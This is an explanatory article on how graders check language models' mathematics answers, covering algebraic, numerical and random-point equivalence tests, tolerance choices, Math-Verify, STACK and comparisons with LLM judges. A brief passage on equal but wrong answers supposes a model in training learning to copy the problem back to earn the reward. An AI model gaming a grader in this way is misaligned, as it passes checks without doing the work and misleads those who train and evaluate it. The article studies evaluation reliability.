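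Grading scripts can give different results even for simple numbers such as 0.5 and 1/2. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a test built from problems in the Putnam university competition, converts both to the same text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares MATH answers by value only when both are plain numerals, so it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different. The paper acknowledges this strict rule may mislabel equivalent forms.

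### Subtracting and simplifying

A computer algebra system stores an expression as a tree of operations and can rewrite it by the rules of algebra. Most graders of language models use SymPy, a free Python library. In Minerva's evaluation, SymPy first converts each normalised answer from LaTeX into such a tree. The program then subtracts one from the other, simplifies the result, and accepts the candidate if it gets zero:

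√2/2 − 1/√2 = √2/2 − √2/2 = 0.

The same calculation shows that x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and nobody has to decide first which form is standard.

On MATH, adding this check to string comparison raised the measured accuracy of a mid-sized Minerva model from 26.5% to 27.6%, and no model or setting in the comparison gained more than 1.2 points. The gains may have been small because the prompt included four solved problems from MATH, which could have taught the models to write answers in the dataset's style.

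Software must read both answers correctly before it can compare them algebraically, but LaTeX describes how a formula looks rather than what it means. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists equal answers that a SymPy-based checker failed to match. In one pair, the reference was −4*n*i with an upright i, and the candidate was −4*in* in ordinary italics. The paper attributes the failure to both the order of the symbols and the two ways of typing i. SymPy ignores the order of ordinary factors in a product, so the typing is the likelier cause. If the parser reads the upright i and the italic i as different symbols, the checker will treat the answers as different.

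A parser can also lose part of an answer without reporting an error. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to grade mathematics on its public leaderboard with a SymPy checker that expected Minerva's answer format. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows that this checker read the equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 as the number 0. If the checker parses the reference answer the same way, it treats all equations that end in "= 0" as equal.

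### Comparing decimal values

A program can calculate the value of each expression and compare the results, without doing any algebra. In the arithmetic that most software uses, √2/2 comes out as 0.7071067811865476 and 1/√2 as 0.7071067811865475. The two expressions are equal, but the last digits differ because the computer rounds at each step, so the comparison needs a tolerance. An absolute tolerance ε accepts a candidate *a* against a reference *b* if |*a* − *b*| ≤ ε, and a relative tolerance accepts it if |*a* − *b*| ≤ ε|*b*|.

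Suppose another model answers 0.7071, which is too small by about 0.0000068. Whether a grader accepts this answer depends on its tolerance, and published graders use very different ones. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, allows an absolute difference of 10⁻⁶. Minerva's evaluation on a second test, made from university course material, used a NumPy comparison function that by default allows 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵|*b*|. Shared grading code commonly uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The grading criteria in *AgentMath* (2025) count two numbers as equal if they have the same sign and differ by no more than 1.0.

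| Rule | Largest difference allowed from √2/2 | 0.7071 | 0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | rejected | rejected |
| NumPy's default | 0.0000071 | accepted | rejected |
| Relative, 10⁻⁴ | 0.000071 | accepted | rejected |
| *AgentMath* | 1.0 | accepted | accepted |

The last rule would also accept 1.5. With a relative tolerance, the allowed error grows with the size of the answer, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts 50,003 when the correct answer is 50,000.

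0.7071 isn't equal to √2/2, because its square is 0.49999041, not 0.5. Whether it should pass depends on the problem. It is wrong if the problem asks for the exact value of cos 45° and right if the problem asks for four decimal places, but none of these rules takes the problem into account. A strict tolerance can also reject the exact value. If the reference is rounded to 0.7071, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ rejects √2/2. The tolerance therefore has to suit the references, and Hugging Face advises users of its current checker to set the precision themselves when the references contain decimals.

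### Testing formulas at random points

If two answers contain variables, a program can substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) use this method in *Catch It Where It Happens* to check equations in a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. They chose it because simplification can be slow or fail. SymPy evaluates both sides of each equation at sampled values and compares them within a tolerance, which takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time.

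If two expressions have clearly different values at even one point where both are defined, they aren't identical. Matching values at the sampled points are weaker evidence, since different expressions may coincide there.

For polynomials, mathematicians can put a limit on that risk. Let *P* be the difference between the reference and the candidate. If the two aren't identical, *P* is a polynomial of some degree *d* that is not zero everywhere. The program draws a value for each variable, independently and with equal probability, from a set of |*S*| numbers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, named after Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel, then guarantees that

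Pr(*P* = 0) ≤ *d* / |*S*|.

With one variable, this follows from the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots.

Suppose the reference is (*x* + *y*)² and the candidate is *x*² + *y*², a common mistake. The difference is 2*xy*, which has degree 2. If the program draws *x* and *y* from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma limits the probability of a false acceptance to 2/100, or 2%. The exact probability is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, because the difference is zero only if *x* or *y* is zero. With three independent draws, the limit falls to 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

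The lemma assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't extend to functions in general. The function sin(π*x*) is zero at every whole number, so a program that samples only whole numbers can't distinguish it from 0. The expressions √(*x*²) and *x* agree at every positive number but not at −1. Allowing a tolerance can produce more false matches, because *x* + e^(−100*x*) differs from *x* everywhere, but by less than 10⁻⁴³ when *x* is above 1. For such functions, agreement at many points makes equality likely but doesn't give a definite error rate. Elimelech and colleagues therefore define their verdict "holds" as numerical agreement, not proof.

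### What no program can decide

No program can correctly determine in every case whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so a general equality test would have to determine whether any given expression is zero for every value of its variable. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always do this correctly in a finite time for expressions in one real variable that combine rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

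The proof turns a problem about whole numbers into a problem about zero. The function sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is a whole number. If *p* is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, the sum

*p*(*x*, *y*)² + sin²(π*x*) + sin²(π*y*)

is therefore zero only where *x* and *y* are whole numbers that solve *p* = 0. With more work, one can construct a function *G* of a single variable that never falls below 1 if the equation has no whole-number solution, and does fall below 1 somewhere if it has one. The expression |*G* − 1| − (*G* − 1) is then zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognise zero could therefore determine whether any equation of this kind has a whole-number solution, and other mathematicians had already proved that no program can do so for a wide enough class of equations.

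Richardson's theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every pair of expressions in the class it covers, so it has little bearing on most test answers. A program can test whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. It can also prove that √2/2 and 1/√2 are equal, because both are positive and both have the square 1/2.

More often, the software fails on a pair that it could settle in principle. STACK, an online system that marks students' mathematics, uses a computer algebra system called Maxima. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, a page of its documentation, gives an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano:

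∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2.

STACK's standard test can't establish that ∛(10 + 6√3) − ∛(6√3 − 10) equals exactly 2, even though the first cube root is √3 + 1 and the second is √3 − 1. Its documentation recommends adding a numerical test in such cases.

Expanding expressions can also take too long. For example, (*x* − *a*)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and (*a* − *x*)⁶⁰⁰⁰ are equal because the power is even, and expanding both would prove it, but STACK's developers consider this much too slow for marking. A random test is fast. If the program draws both variables from a million whole numbers, the Schwartz–Zippel limit on the chance that two unequal expressions of this degree match in a single draw is 6,000 in a million, or 0.6%.

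Checkers set a time limit and usually reject an answer if the comparison doesn't finish. Minerva's evaluation allowed five seconds for simplification and marked the answers as not equivalent if it took longer. *Putnam-AXIOM* also marks answers as not equivalent after any timeout, parsing error or unexpected exception, and describes the result as robust and deterministic. A time limit can undermine this, because a comparison that leads to acceptance on a fast computer may time out on a slower one.

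This policy avoids accepting unverified answers, but it may reject a correct answer whenever the software fails. Elimelech and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" and "timeout". Their program interrupts the model only when the outcome is "fails". A grader that must return a yes or no for every answer could still report its timeouts separately, so readers can tell how many rejections came from a completed comparison.

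### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's old checker with *Math-Verify*, a library that combines these methods. The library's documentation divides grading into three steps.

1. **Extraction.** The program searches the response with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first. It returns the first match that it can convert into a SymPy object, so a response doesn't have to end with one fixed sentence.
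2. **Conversion.** The program repairs common LaTeX errors, such as a `\frac13` without braces, and removes units. It turns "x = 1" into 1 and 10% into 0.1. A grammar for LaTeX then converts the text into a SymPy number, expression, set, matrix or equation.
3. **Comparison.** The program compares the texts and then the SymPy objects, which takes care of cases such as *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. For numerical expressions, it also compares values at a chosen precision and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Other kinds of answer have their own rules.

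Math-Verify should accept √2/2 and 1/√2 as equivalent because they have the same value, though they are written differently. Whether it also accepts 0.7071 depends on the rounding precision. The documentation gives 0.333333 as a match for 1/3, which suggests rounding to six decimal places. At that precision, √2/2 becomes 0.707107, so 0.7071 would not match.

Sets, intervals and matrices need their own rules because subtraction doesn't always make sense for them. Math-Verify compares finite sets element by element and intervals by their endpoints. It checks that two matrices have the same shape and then compares their entries. It treats *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≥ *a* as the same inequality. The old leaderboard checker lacked several of these rules. It failed to match {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}, "k = 1" with 1, and 7√(1/2) with 7√0.5.

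Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when the program's verdict is used as a reward in training. The program then doesn't repair malformed fractions and roots in the model's answer, because the aim is to teach the model to write valid LaTeX. A correct answer in malformed LaTeX can therefore pass in an evaluation but fail in training.

### Classifying the answer first

The right comparison depends on what kind of object the answer is, and the text doesn't always show that. For example, "(0, 1)" can be a point in the plane or the interval of numbers between 0 and 1. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) describes a checker that classifies the answer before comparing it. The checker has ten types (real number, complex number, set, interval, vector, matrix, expression, function, equation and inequality) and an eleventh category for everything else.

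The program uses simple rules to guess the type from the reference and the candidate, for example by looking for the LaTeX command that begins a matrix. It then runs the comparison for that type. It has two basic tests, one for real numbers and one for expressions, and uses them to compare answers with several parts, part by part. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is the point (√2, 7π/4, −6) and the candidate gives its coordinates as long decimals. The program compares the coordinates one at a time and accepts the candidate, which MATH's script had rejected.

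If this process ends in a rejection or an error, the checker can use a language model to read the question and the reference and choose the type again. The program then repeats the comparison with the new type. The language model judges equivalence itself only if this second comparison produces an error. Ordinary code therefore makes most of the decisions, but the language model never reviews an answer that the first comparison accepted. If the rules misclassify two points as two intervals and accept them, no later step can correct the mistake.

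On the MATH test set, the version without a language model agreed with Zhang and colleagues' labels 97.2% of the time, and MATH's script agreed with them 92.5% of the time.

### Conventions that someone has to choose

Even when the program assigns the right type to both expressions, mathematics alone does not determine whether some pairs should count as equal. The designer of the checker or the author of the question has to choose a convention.

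| Pair | What the convention must settle | A choice in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 5, 3, 2 | whether order matters | Zhang and colleagues ignore the order if the question asks for a set |
| 10% and 10 | what the percent sign does | MATH's script deletes the sign; Math-Verify turns 10% into 0.1 |
| 10 km and 10 cm | whether units count | Minerva's script deletes both units |
| *x* = 2 and (*x* − 2)² = 0 | whether a repeated root matters | STACK treats them as different |
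| *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *g*(*y*) = *y*² | whether names matter | *AgentMath* treats them as equal |
| *x* + 1 and (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1) | whether one undefined point matters | *AgentMath* rejects a change of domain if it affects the conclusion |

One widely copied grader allows for percentages by accepting an answer that matches the reference, a hundredth of it, or a hundred times it. If the reference is 50, the grader accepts 0.5, 50 and 5,000. It therefore gives credit for a percentage written as a decimal, but also for an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100.

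Deleting units works when the question specifies the unit, since "10 cm" and "10" then mean the same thing. But it does not convert between units, so "0.5–1.4 m", a correct answer to the earlier question about sea levels, would still not match "50–140 cm", because the numbers differ once the units are gone.

Whether to accept renamed variables is debatable, and checking for them can take a lot of computation. STACK has a separate test that tries to match the variables of one expression to those of the other. It tries every possible matching, and the number of matchings grows so quickly that the test only works for up to four variables. A question author can also exclude a variable from the renaming, so that in *A* sin(*x*) + *B* cos(*x*), for example, a student may call the constants anything but must keep *x*.

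Whether two expressions are equal can also depend on the values their variables may take. For example, √(*x*²) equals *x* only if *x* can't be negative. Lambda Feedback, another system for marking students' answers, lets the question's author attach an assumption to each symbol, which SymPy can use. A typical test for language models stores only a reference answer, so the checker has to apply the same assumptions to every problem.

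A convention may also be a side effect of how the software works. STACK treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different sets, though both contain the same number. It can't subtract one set from another, so it writes the elements in a standard form and compares the resulting text. A stronger simplification would give both elements the same form, but STACK doesn't apply it automatically because it would also expand expressions such as (*x* − *a*)⁶⁰⁰⁰.

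### When an equal answer is wrong

Suppose the problem was "rationalise the denominator of 1/√2", which means rewriting the fraction without a root at the bottom. The reference is still √2/2. A model that answers 1/√2 has only copied the fraction from the problem, and every algebraic or numerical test described above will accept its answer. MATH's script will correctly reject it this time, but only because the script can't detect that the two numbers are equal.

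The same can happen whenever the task is to expand, factorise, simplify or solve. An integral is equal to its value, and an equation has the same solutions as the list of its roots. A model in training could therefore learn to copy the problem to earn the reward. Math-Verify guards against one such case. It rejects the inequality 1 < *x* < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), because a model asked to solve an inequality might just repeat it. It accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality, so the result depends on the order in which a user passes the two answers to the program.

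Systems for marking students' work solve this more generally by testing equality and form separately. An example from STACK, which Chris Sangwin first developed for university mathematics, is a student who has to expand (*x* + 1)².

| Response | Equal to (*x* + 1)² | Expanded | Like terms collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x* + 1)² | yes | no | yes |
| *x*² + *x* + *x* + 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2*x* + *x*² + 1 | yes | yes | yes |
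| *x*² + 1 | no | yes | yes |

Only the third response has all of these properties, though its terms aren't in the usual order. The question's author decides which properties to require and whether the order matters, and can give partial credit or different feedback for each property.

STACK also offers several equality tests, which differ in strictness. The most common, AlgEquiv, checks whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero, much as Minerva's evaluation did, and accepts the first three responses. A stricter test, EqualComAss, only allows changes in the order and grouping of sums and products, so it treats *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* as equal but not *x* + *x* and 2*x*. With *x*² + 2*x* + 1 as the reference, it accepts only the third response. It would also reject 1/√2 if the reference were √2/2, so it suits the problem about the denominator. The strictest test,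 CasEqual, requires the two expressions to have the same tree of operations.

Another STACK test checks whether two systems of polynomial equations have the same solutions. The documentation warns that passing the test doesn't show that a student has solved anything, because *x*² = 1 and (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) = 0 count as equivalent. The question's author has to test separately whether the response has the form of a solution.

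This approach requires someone to write down the required form for each question. MATH's reference answers follow a house style, but the dataset doesn't record whether a given problem requires it. If a problem asks for the length of a side, 1/√2 and √2/2 are both correct, but 1/√2 is wrong for the problem that asks for a rationalized denominator. A checker that receives only the two expressions has to grade both cases the same way.

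## How often do rule-based mathematics checkers get the verdict wrong?

On mathematics tests, the better rule-based checkers reject about 5% to 14% of right answers and accept very few wrong ones. These rates apply when the checker finds the answer in the response. If a model puts its answers somewhere the checker doesn't search, the checker can reject most of the right ones.

### A leaderboard graded twice

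Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available language models on several tests. Its mathematics test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 problems from the highest difficulty level of MATH. The prompt included five worked examples, and models had to end their answers with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The leaderboard's SymPy checker looked for the answer only in a sentence of that form.

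In February 2025, after users had reported problems, Hugging Face replaced this checker with Math-Verify and published examples of its faults.

| Step | Model's answer | What the old checker did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | found no answer |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | found no answer |
| Conversion | 100% | failed on the percent sign |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | failed on the intervals |
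| Comparison | 0.333333, for 1/3 | treated them as different |
| Comparison | a matrix of ones, for the same matrix | treated them as different |

Hugging Face then graded all 3,751 models again. On average, a model's score rose by 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. Hugging Face attributes the gains in these subjects to answers written as sets or matrices. Those answers can't fully explain a gain that large, because it means the old checker had rejected almost every right answer the model gave.

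Models that put their answers in a box gained the most. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, followed closely by Qwen derivatives. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face reports no human check of the new verdicts, so the gains show how many more answers Math-Verify accepts, but not how many of those are right. In the library's documentation, Hugging Face also presents Math-Verify as the most accurate checker because it gives the highest MATH score, 13.3%, compared with 12.9% from Qwen's checker and 8.0% from one widely used grading program. But a higher score doesn't show that a checker is more accurate, since one that accepted every answer would give a score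 of 100%.

### Extraction faults and equivalence faults

Since the new checker changed all three steps at once, the correction doesn't show which step caused most of the errors. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post on a personal website, comes closer to showing this by grading the same responses in three ways. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model each answered every problem eight times. The problems came from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 30 problems from each year.

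The prompt told the models to end with a line beginning "Answer:". Qwen3 had learned in training to put its final answer in a box, and it often wrote the box but not the line. The strictest of the three graders looks for the "Answer:" line in the last 300 characters and compares the cleaned-up text with the reference. The second makes the same comparison but accepts an answer in a box if it can't find the line. The third is Math-Verify.

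| Model and test | "Answer:" line only | Line or box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3 14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

For the 8B model on MATH-500, looking for a boxed answer added 59.6 points, which the post attributes to extraction. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2, which the post attributes to equivalence. Math-Verify also changes the extraction rules, though, so some of the 18.2 points may come from extraction.

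The AIME results offer a rough comparison because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which can rarely be written in several equivalent ways. On these problems, switching to Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 3.3 points, or three to eight answers out of 240. Most of the 18-point gain on MATH-500, and of the 23-point gain for the 14B model, therefore probably came from recognizing equivalent answers.

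The post lists 2√2 for √8 and *x*² − 2*x* + 1 for (*x* − 1)² among the answers that only Math-Verify accepted. The second would be a false acceptance if the problem asked for a factorisation. The post reports no human labels either, so even 96.35% may not be the model's true accuracy.

Math-Verify also fails to extract some answers. After training with CRISP, a method for making models reason more briefly, the models often wrote the "Answer:" line but no box. Outside LaTeX delimiters, Math-Verify recognises only numbers and simple arithmetic, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn", "north" or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

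The measured effect of the training depends on the grader. The 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 66.4 points with the strictest grader and by 7.6 with the one that also accepts boxes, but fell by 3.4 with Math-Verify. The post also reports a second pass that puts whatever follows "Answer:" into a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the trained model's 4,000 answers, nearly all of the apparent loss. For the 14B model, it recovered 219 answers, or 5.5 points, which turned an apparent loss of 3.5 points into a gain of at least 1.2.

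### Checkers compared with labelled answers

To measure how often checkers are wrong, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four collections that developers use to train models in mathematics, and gathered 2,000 responses per collection from four models. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong by comparing its answer with the reference answer, given the question.

To check GPT-4o's labels, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that covers subjects such as physics and finance. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs, with a Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93 overall and at least 0.91 on each collection.

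The labels record whether an answer matches the reference, so they can't show when the reference itself is wrong. GPT-4o also received only the extracted answer, not the full response. If extraction lost a correct answer, GPT-4o may have labelled the response incorrect. The study therefore mainly measures errors in conversion and comparison.

The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted. All responses are from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models. The checker from verl, a training library, mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX.

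| Collection | verl | Qwen | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Averaged over the four mathematics collections, recall was 86% for verl's checker, 92% for Qwen's and 93% for Math-Verify. According to the paper's introduction, rule-based checkers reject 14% of right answers on average, but this figure fits only verl's checker. The two checkers that parse LaTeX rejected about half as many.

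Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was close to 100% on mathematics for all three checkers. The lowest figure was 98.8%, for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. Precision alone doesn't give the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, because precision also depends on how many answers are right. If Math-Verify graded 1,000 answers with the precision and recall it had on Skywork-OR1, and 800 were right, it would accept about 702 of those and 8 or 9 wrong ones, or 4% of the 200 wrong answers. If only 500 were right, it would accept about 5 of the 500 wrong answers, or 1%.

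Other evidence also suggests that false acceptances are rare. In Cai and colleagues' count of 500 MATH answers, the rule-based checker made 52 false rejections but, as Gupta and Joshi note, no false acceptances.

Many of the false rejections involve conventions that a reader would recognize but a program may not handle. One problem asks for the number of points at which the diagonals of an *n*-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is C with a subscript *n* and a superscript 4, which means the number of ways to choose four of *n* things. The model answered *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, which is the same number. In another problem, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. A checker that deletes the degree sign compares π/4 with 45 and rejects the answer.

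Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the right answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models and a larger share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to check. A checker's false-rejection rate therefore depends partly on the model it grades.

Of the mathematics datasets, Skywork-OR1 was the one on which all three checkers had their lowest recall. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can still make mistakes when a solution has unusual formatting or a problem has several answers, and that parsing the reference answer directly can alter it. An altered reference can affect the verdict on every response to a problem, since the checker compares them all with it.

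Errors tend to cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. By the standard formula, eight such responses give about as much information about the error rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problem. Even so, sampling more responses to the same problems is a poor way to average out a checker's mistakes.

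### Rewriting the reference answers

Labelling answers takes time, and a sample of real answers may contain few examples of any particular form. Xin, an independent researcher, avoided both problems in a preprint from September 2026 by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. If a checker accepts 1/3 but rejects 12/36, it has made a mistake, and nobody needs to label the pair to know that. Xin wanted to explain an earlier Hugging Face finding that a standard grading program accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself.

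The audit uses 2,990 reference answers from the MATH, GSM8K and Big-Math collections. Xin added 2,000 invented answers because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 groups. Most leave the value unchanged. Some add a box, a unit or an introductory phrase, which a checker may not be designed to handle. Others change the value, so the checker should reject the result.

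Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts on these pairs:

- a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics code, which cleans up the text and compares it;
- a cascade that looks for identical text, then compares numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then tries SymPy;
- Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction;
- Math-Verify with plain-expression extraction only, which is meant for answers such as "1/2".

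Xin decided which groups of rewrites each checker should handle and called those groups the checker's contract. The acceptance rates count only equivalent rewrites within the contract, which leaves 114,055 verdicts. Xin published the first and last columns of the table below, and the middle column follows from the published failure counts.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without whitespace and punctuation rewrites | Without invented answers |
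|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 94.7% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 79.0% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 62.1% | 57.5% |

Xin concludes that changes to whitespace and punctuation, such as adding a full stop or a line break after the answer, are the main cause of false rejections. These changes caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. However, they also make up half of all the equivalent rewrites and 68% of those in the plain setting's contract, so 74.1% is only slightly more than their share. For the string normaliser, they make up 55% of the pairs and caused 50.3% of the failures.

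Only the LaTeX setting had unusual trouble with the whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Without them, it rises from third place to first, so the audit's ranking depends heavily on how many rewrites of each kind Xin included.

The invented answers also affect the ranking. Without them, the string normaliser drops from 95.2% to 87.8%, just behind the cascade, although Xin writes that the order of the checkers stays the same.

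The cascade failed only by crashing or timing out, and it failed on all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets. SymPy can reduce 12/36, and Xin attributes the failures to parsing. If the parsing were fixed, the cascade might accept far more answers.

Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's 31,266 pairs. Of these pairs, 8,313 fall outside what the plain setting is specified to handle, and the published rejection rates imply that nearly half of the disagreements occurred there. On the other 22,953 pairs, the settings disagreed at most 37% of the time, which is still a large difference for two settings of the same library.

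None of these percentages estimates how often a checker rejects correct answers from a model, because models don't produce the rewrites in the proportions that Xin used. Xin acknowledges this but still calls the measurement a lower bound on false rejections in real responses. That doesn't follow, because if models seldom leave a full stop inside the answer, a checker that fails on full stops will do better in practice than in the audit.

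### Settings and delimiters

According to Hugging Face, Math-Verify's LaTeX extraction works only on expressions inside delimiters, such as dollar signs or a box, and finds nothing in a bare "x = 1". Xin's paper prints its examples without delimiters and doesn't state whether the program added any before calling the library.

The results suggest that the program did add delimiters to the answers, at least for the LaTeX setting, because that setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions. This would be hard to explain if it had extracted nothing. But if the program put delimiters around the whole string, a full stop added to the answer ended up inside them. Writers normally put the full stop after the closing dollar sign, and the audit doesn't show how Math-Verify handles that. The LaTeX setting also rejected a quarter of the boxed answers, though Hugging Face recommends that format. Some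 of the measured failures may therefore come from how the audit passed its strings to Math-Verify.

The plain setting was a poor match for many of the answers. Hugging Face recommends it for references that are simple numbers, but Xin's references include LaTeX fractions and roots. The plain setting rejected exactly half of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites (7,852 of 15,704), which suggests that certain rewrites failed regardless of the answer. The 53.8% at the bottom of the range mostly reflects the wrong choice of setting.

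Math-Verify's default combines LaTeX and plain-expression extraction, according to its documentation, although Xin describes the LaTeX setting as the default. Software built on Math-Verify uses other combinations. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a library for training models, uses LaTeX extraction for the reference and both kinds for the response. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, from an open-source toolkit for AI agents, can add delimiters to bare LaTeX, but this option is off by default. A user who stores references as bare LaTeX and leaves the option off could lose many right answers without seeing an error message.

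Writing only "graded with Math-Verify" therefore doesn't fully describe the checker. Xin recommends also reporting the library's version, its extraction settings and the version of the parser it runs on. The audit used Math-Verify 0.9.0, which was released in January 2026 according to PyPI, the public index of Python software.

### When 10,001 passes for 10,000

The audit also found that the cascade's numerical rule makes it accept some wrong answers. Xin changed whole-number references by one and recorded which checkers accepted the result. The string normaliser and both settings of Math-Verify rejected every changed number. The cascade rejected all 1,081 changed numbers whose reference was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more.

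The cascade allows an error of up to 10⁻⁴ times the reference, so an answer that is off by one passes whenever the reference is at least 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 for a reference of 10,000, where the largest error allowed is exactly 1, but rejects 10,000 for a reference of 9,999, where the limit is 0.9999.

The cascade accepted 206 of the 1,287 changed numbers, a false-acceptance rate of 16.0%. This rate mainly reflects how many of Xin's references were large. The same rule would never accept an answer that is off by one on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but it would accept every such answer on a set of counting problems with answers in the tens of thousands. The audit doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes, but miscounting by one is a common error in counting problems.

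A checker can avoid the fault by comparing whole numbers exactly and applying the tolerance only to decimals. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places also works, because the allowed error doesn't grow with the answer. CAMEL-AI rounds to six places by default, so it treats 10,001 and 10,000 as different.

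## Do language-model judges and trained verifiers grade mathematics better?

A language model can recognise many right answers that a rule-based checker rejects, but it also accepts wrong ones, which the better rule-based checkers almost never do. In one comparison, a language model made nearly five times as many mistakes as the rules. In another, a much newer model made about half as many mistakes as the rules on the disputed answers. Some graders therefore apply the rules first and use a model to review only the answers the rules reject.

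### The same answers graded both ways

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues graded 500 answers twice, once with a rule-based checker and once with a language model. The problems came from MATH-500 and the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics.

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances | All mistakes |
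|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 | 52 (10.4%) |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) | 249 (49.8%) |

All percentages are out of the 500 answers. The language model graded 251 of them correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

The appendix with these counts doesn't name the language model. The only one named in the experimental set-up is TinyV, a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. According to the paper, the verifier received the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It therefore had to work out whether the mathematics was right, which is much harder than comparing two answers and may explain many of its mistakes. Some language-model judges also accept responses with no mathematical content.

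A judge can be too lenient even when it receives the reference answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, studied why models fail at problems whose individual steps they can solve. To choose a grader, they compared their rule-based checker, which uses Math-Verify as its last step, with two judges, the small open model Qwen3-8B-Base and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 graded responses to problems from AIME and from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems.

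| Judge and responses | Both accept | Both reject | Only the judge accepts | Only the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 400 mixed responses | 217 | 124 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, 698 NuminaMath responses | 112 | 460 | 125 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, 299 AIME responses | 55 | 242 | 2 | 0 |

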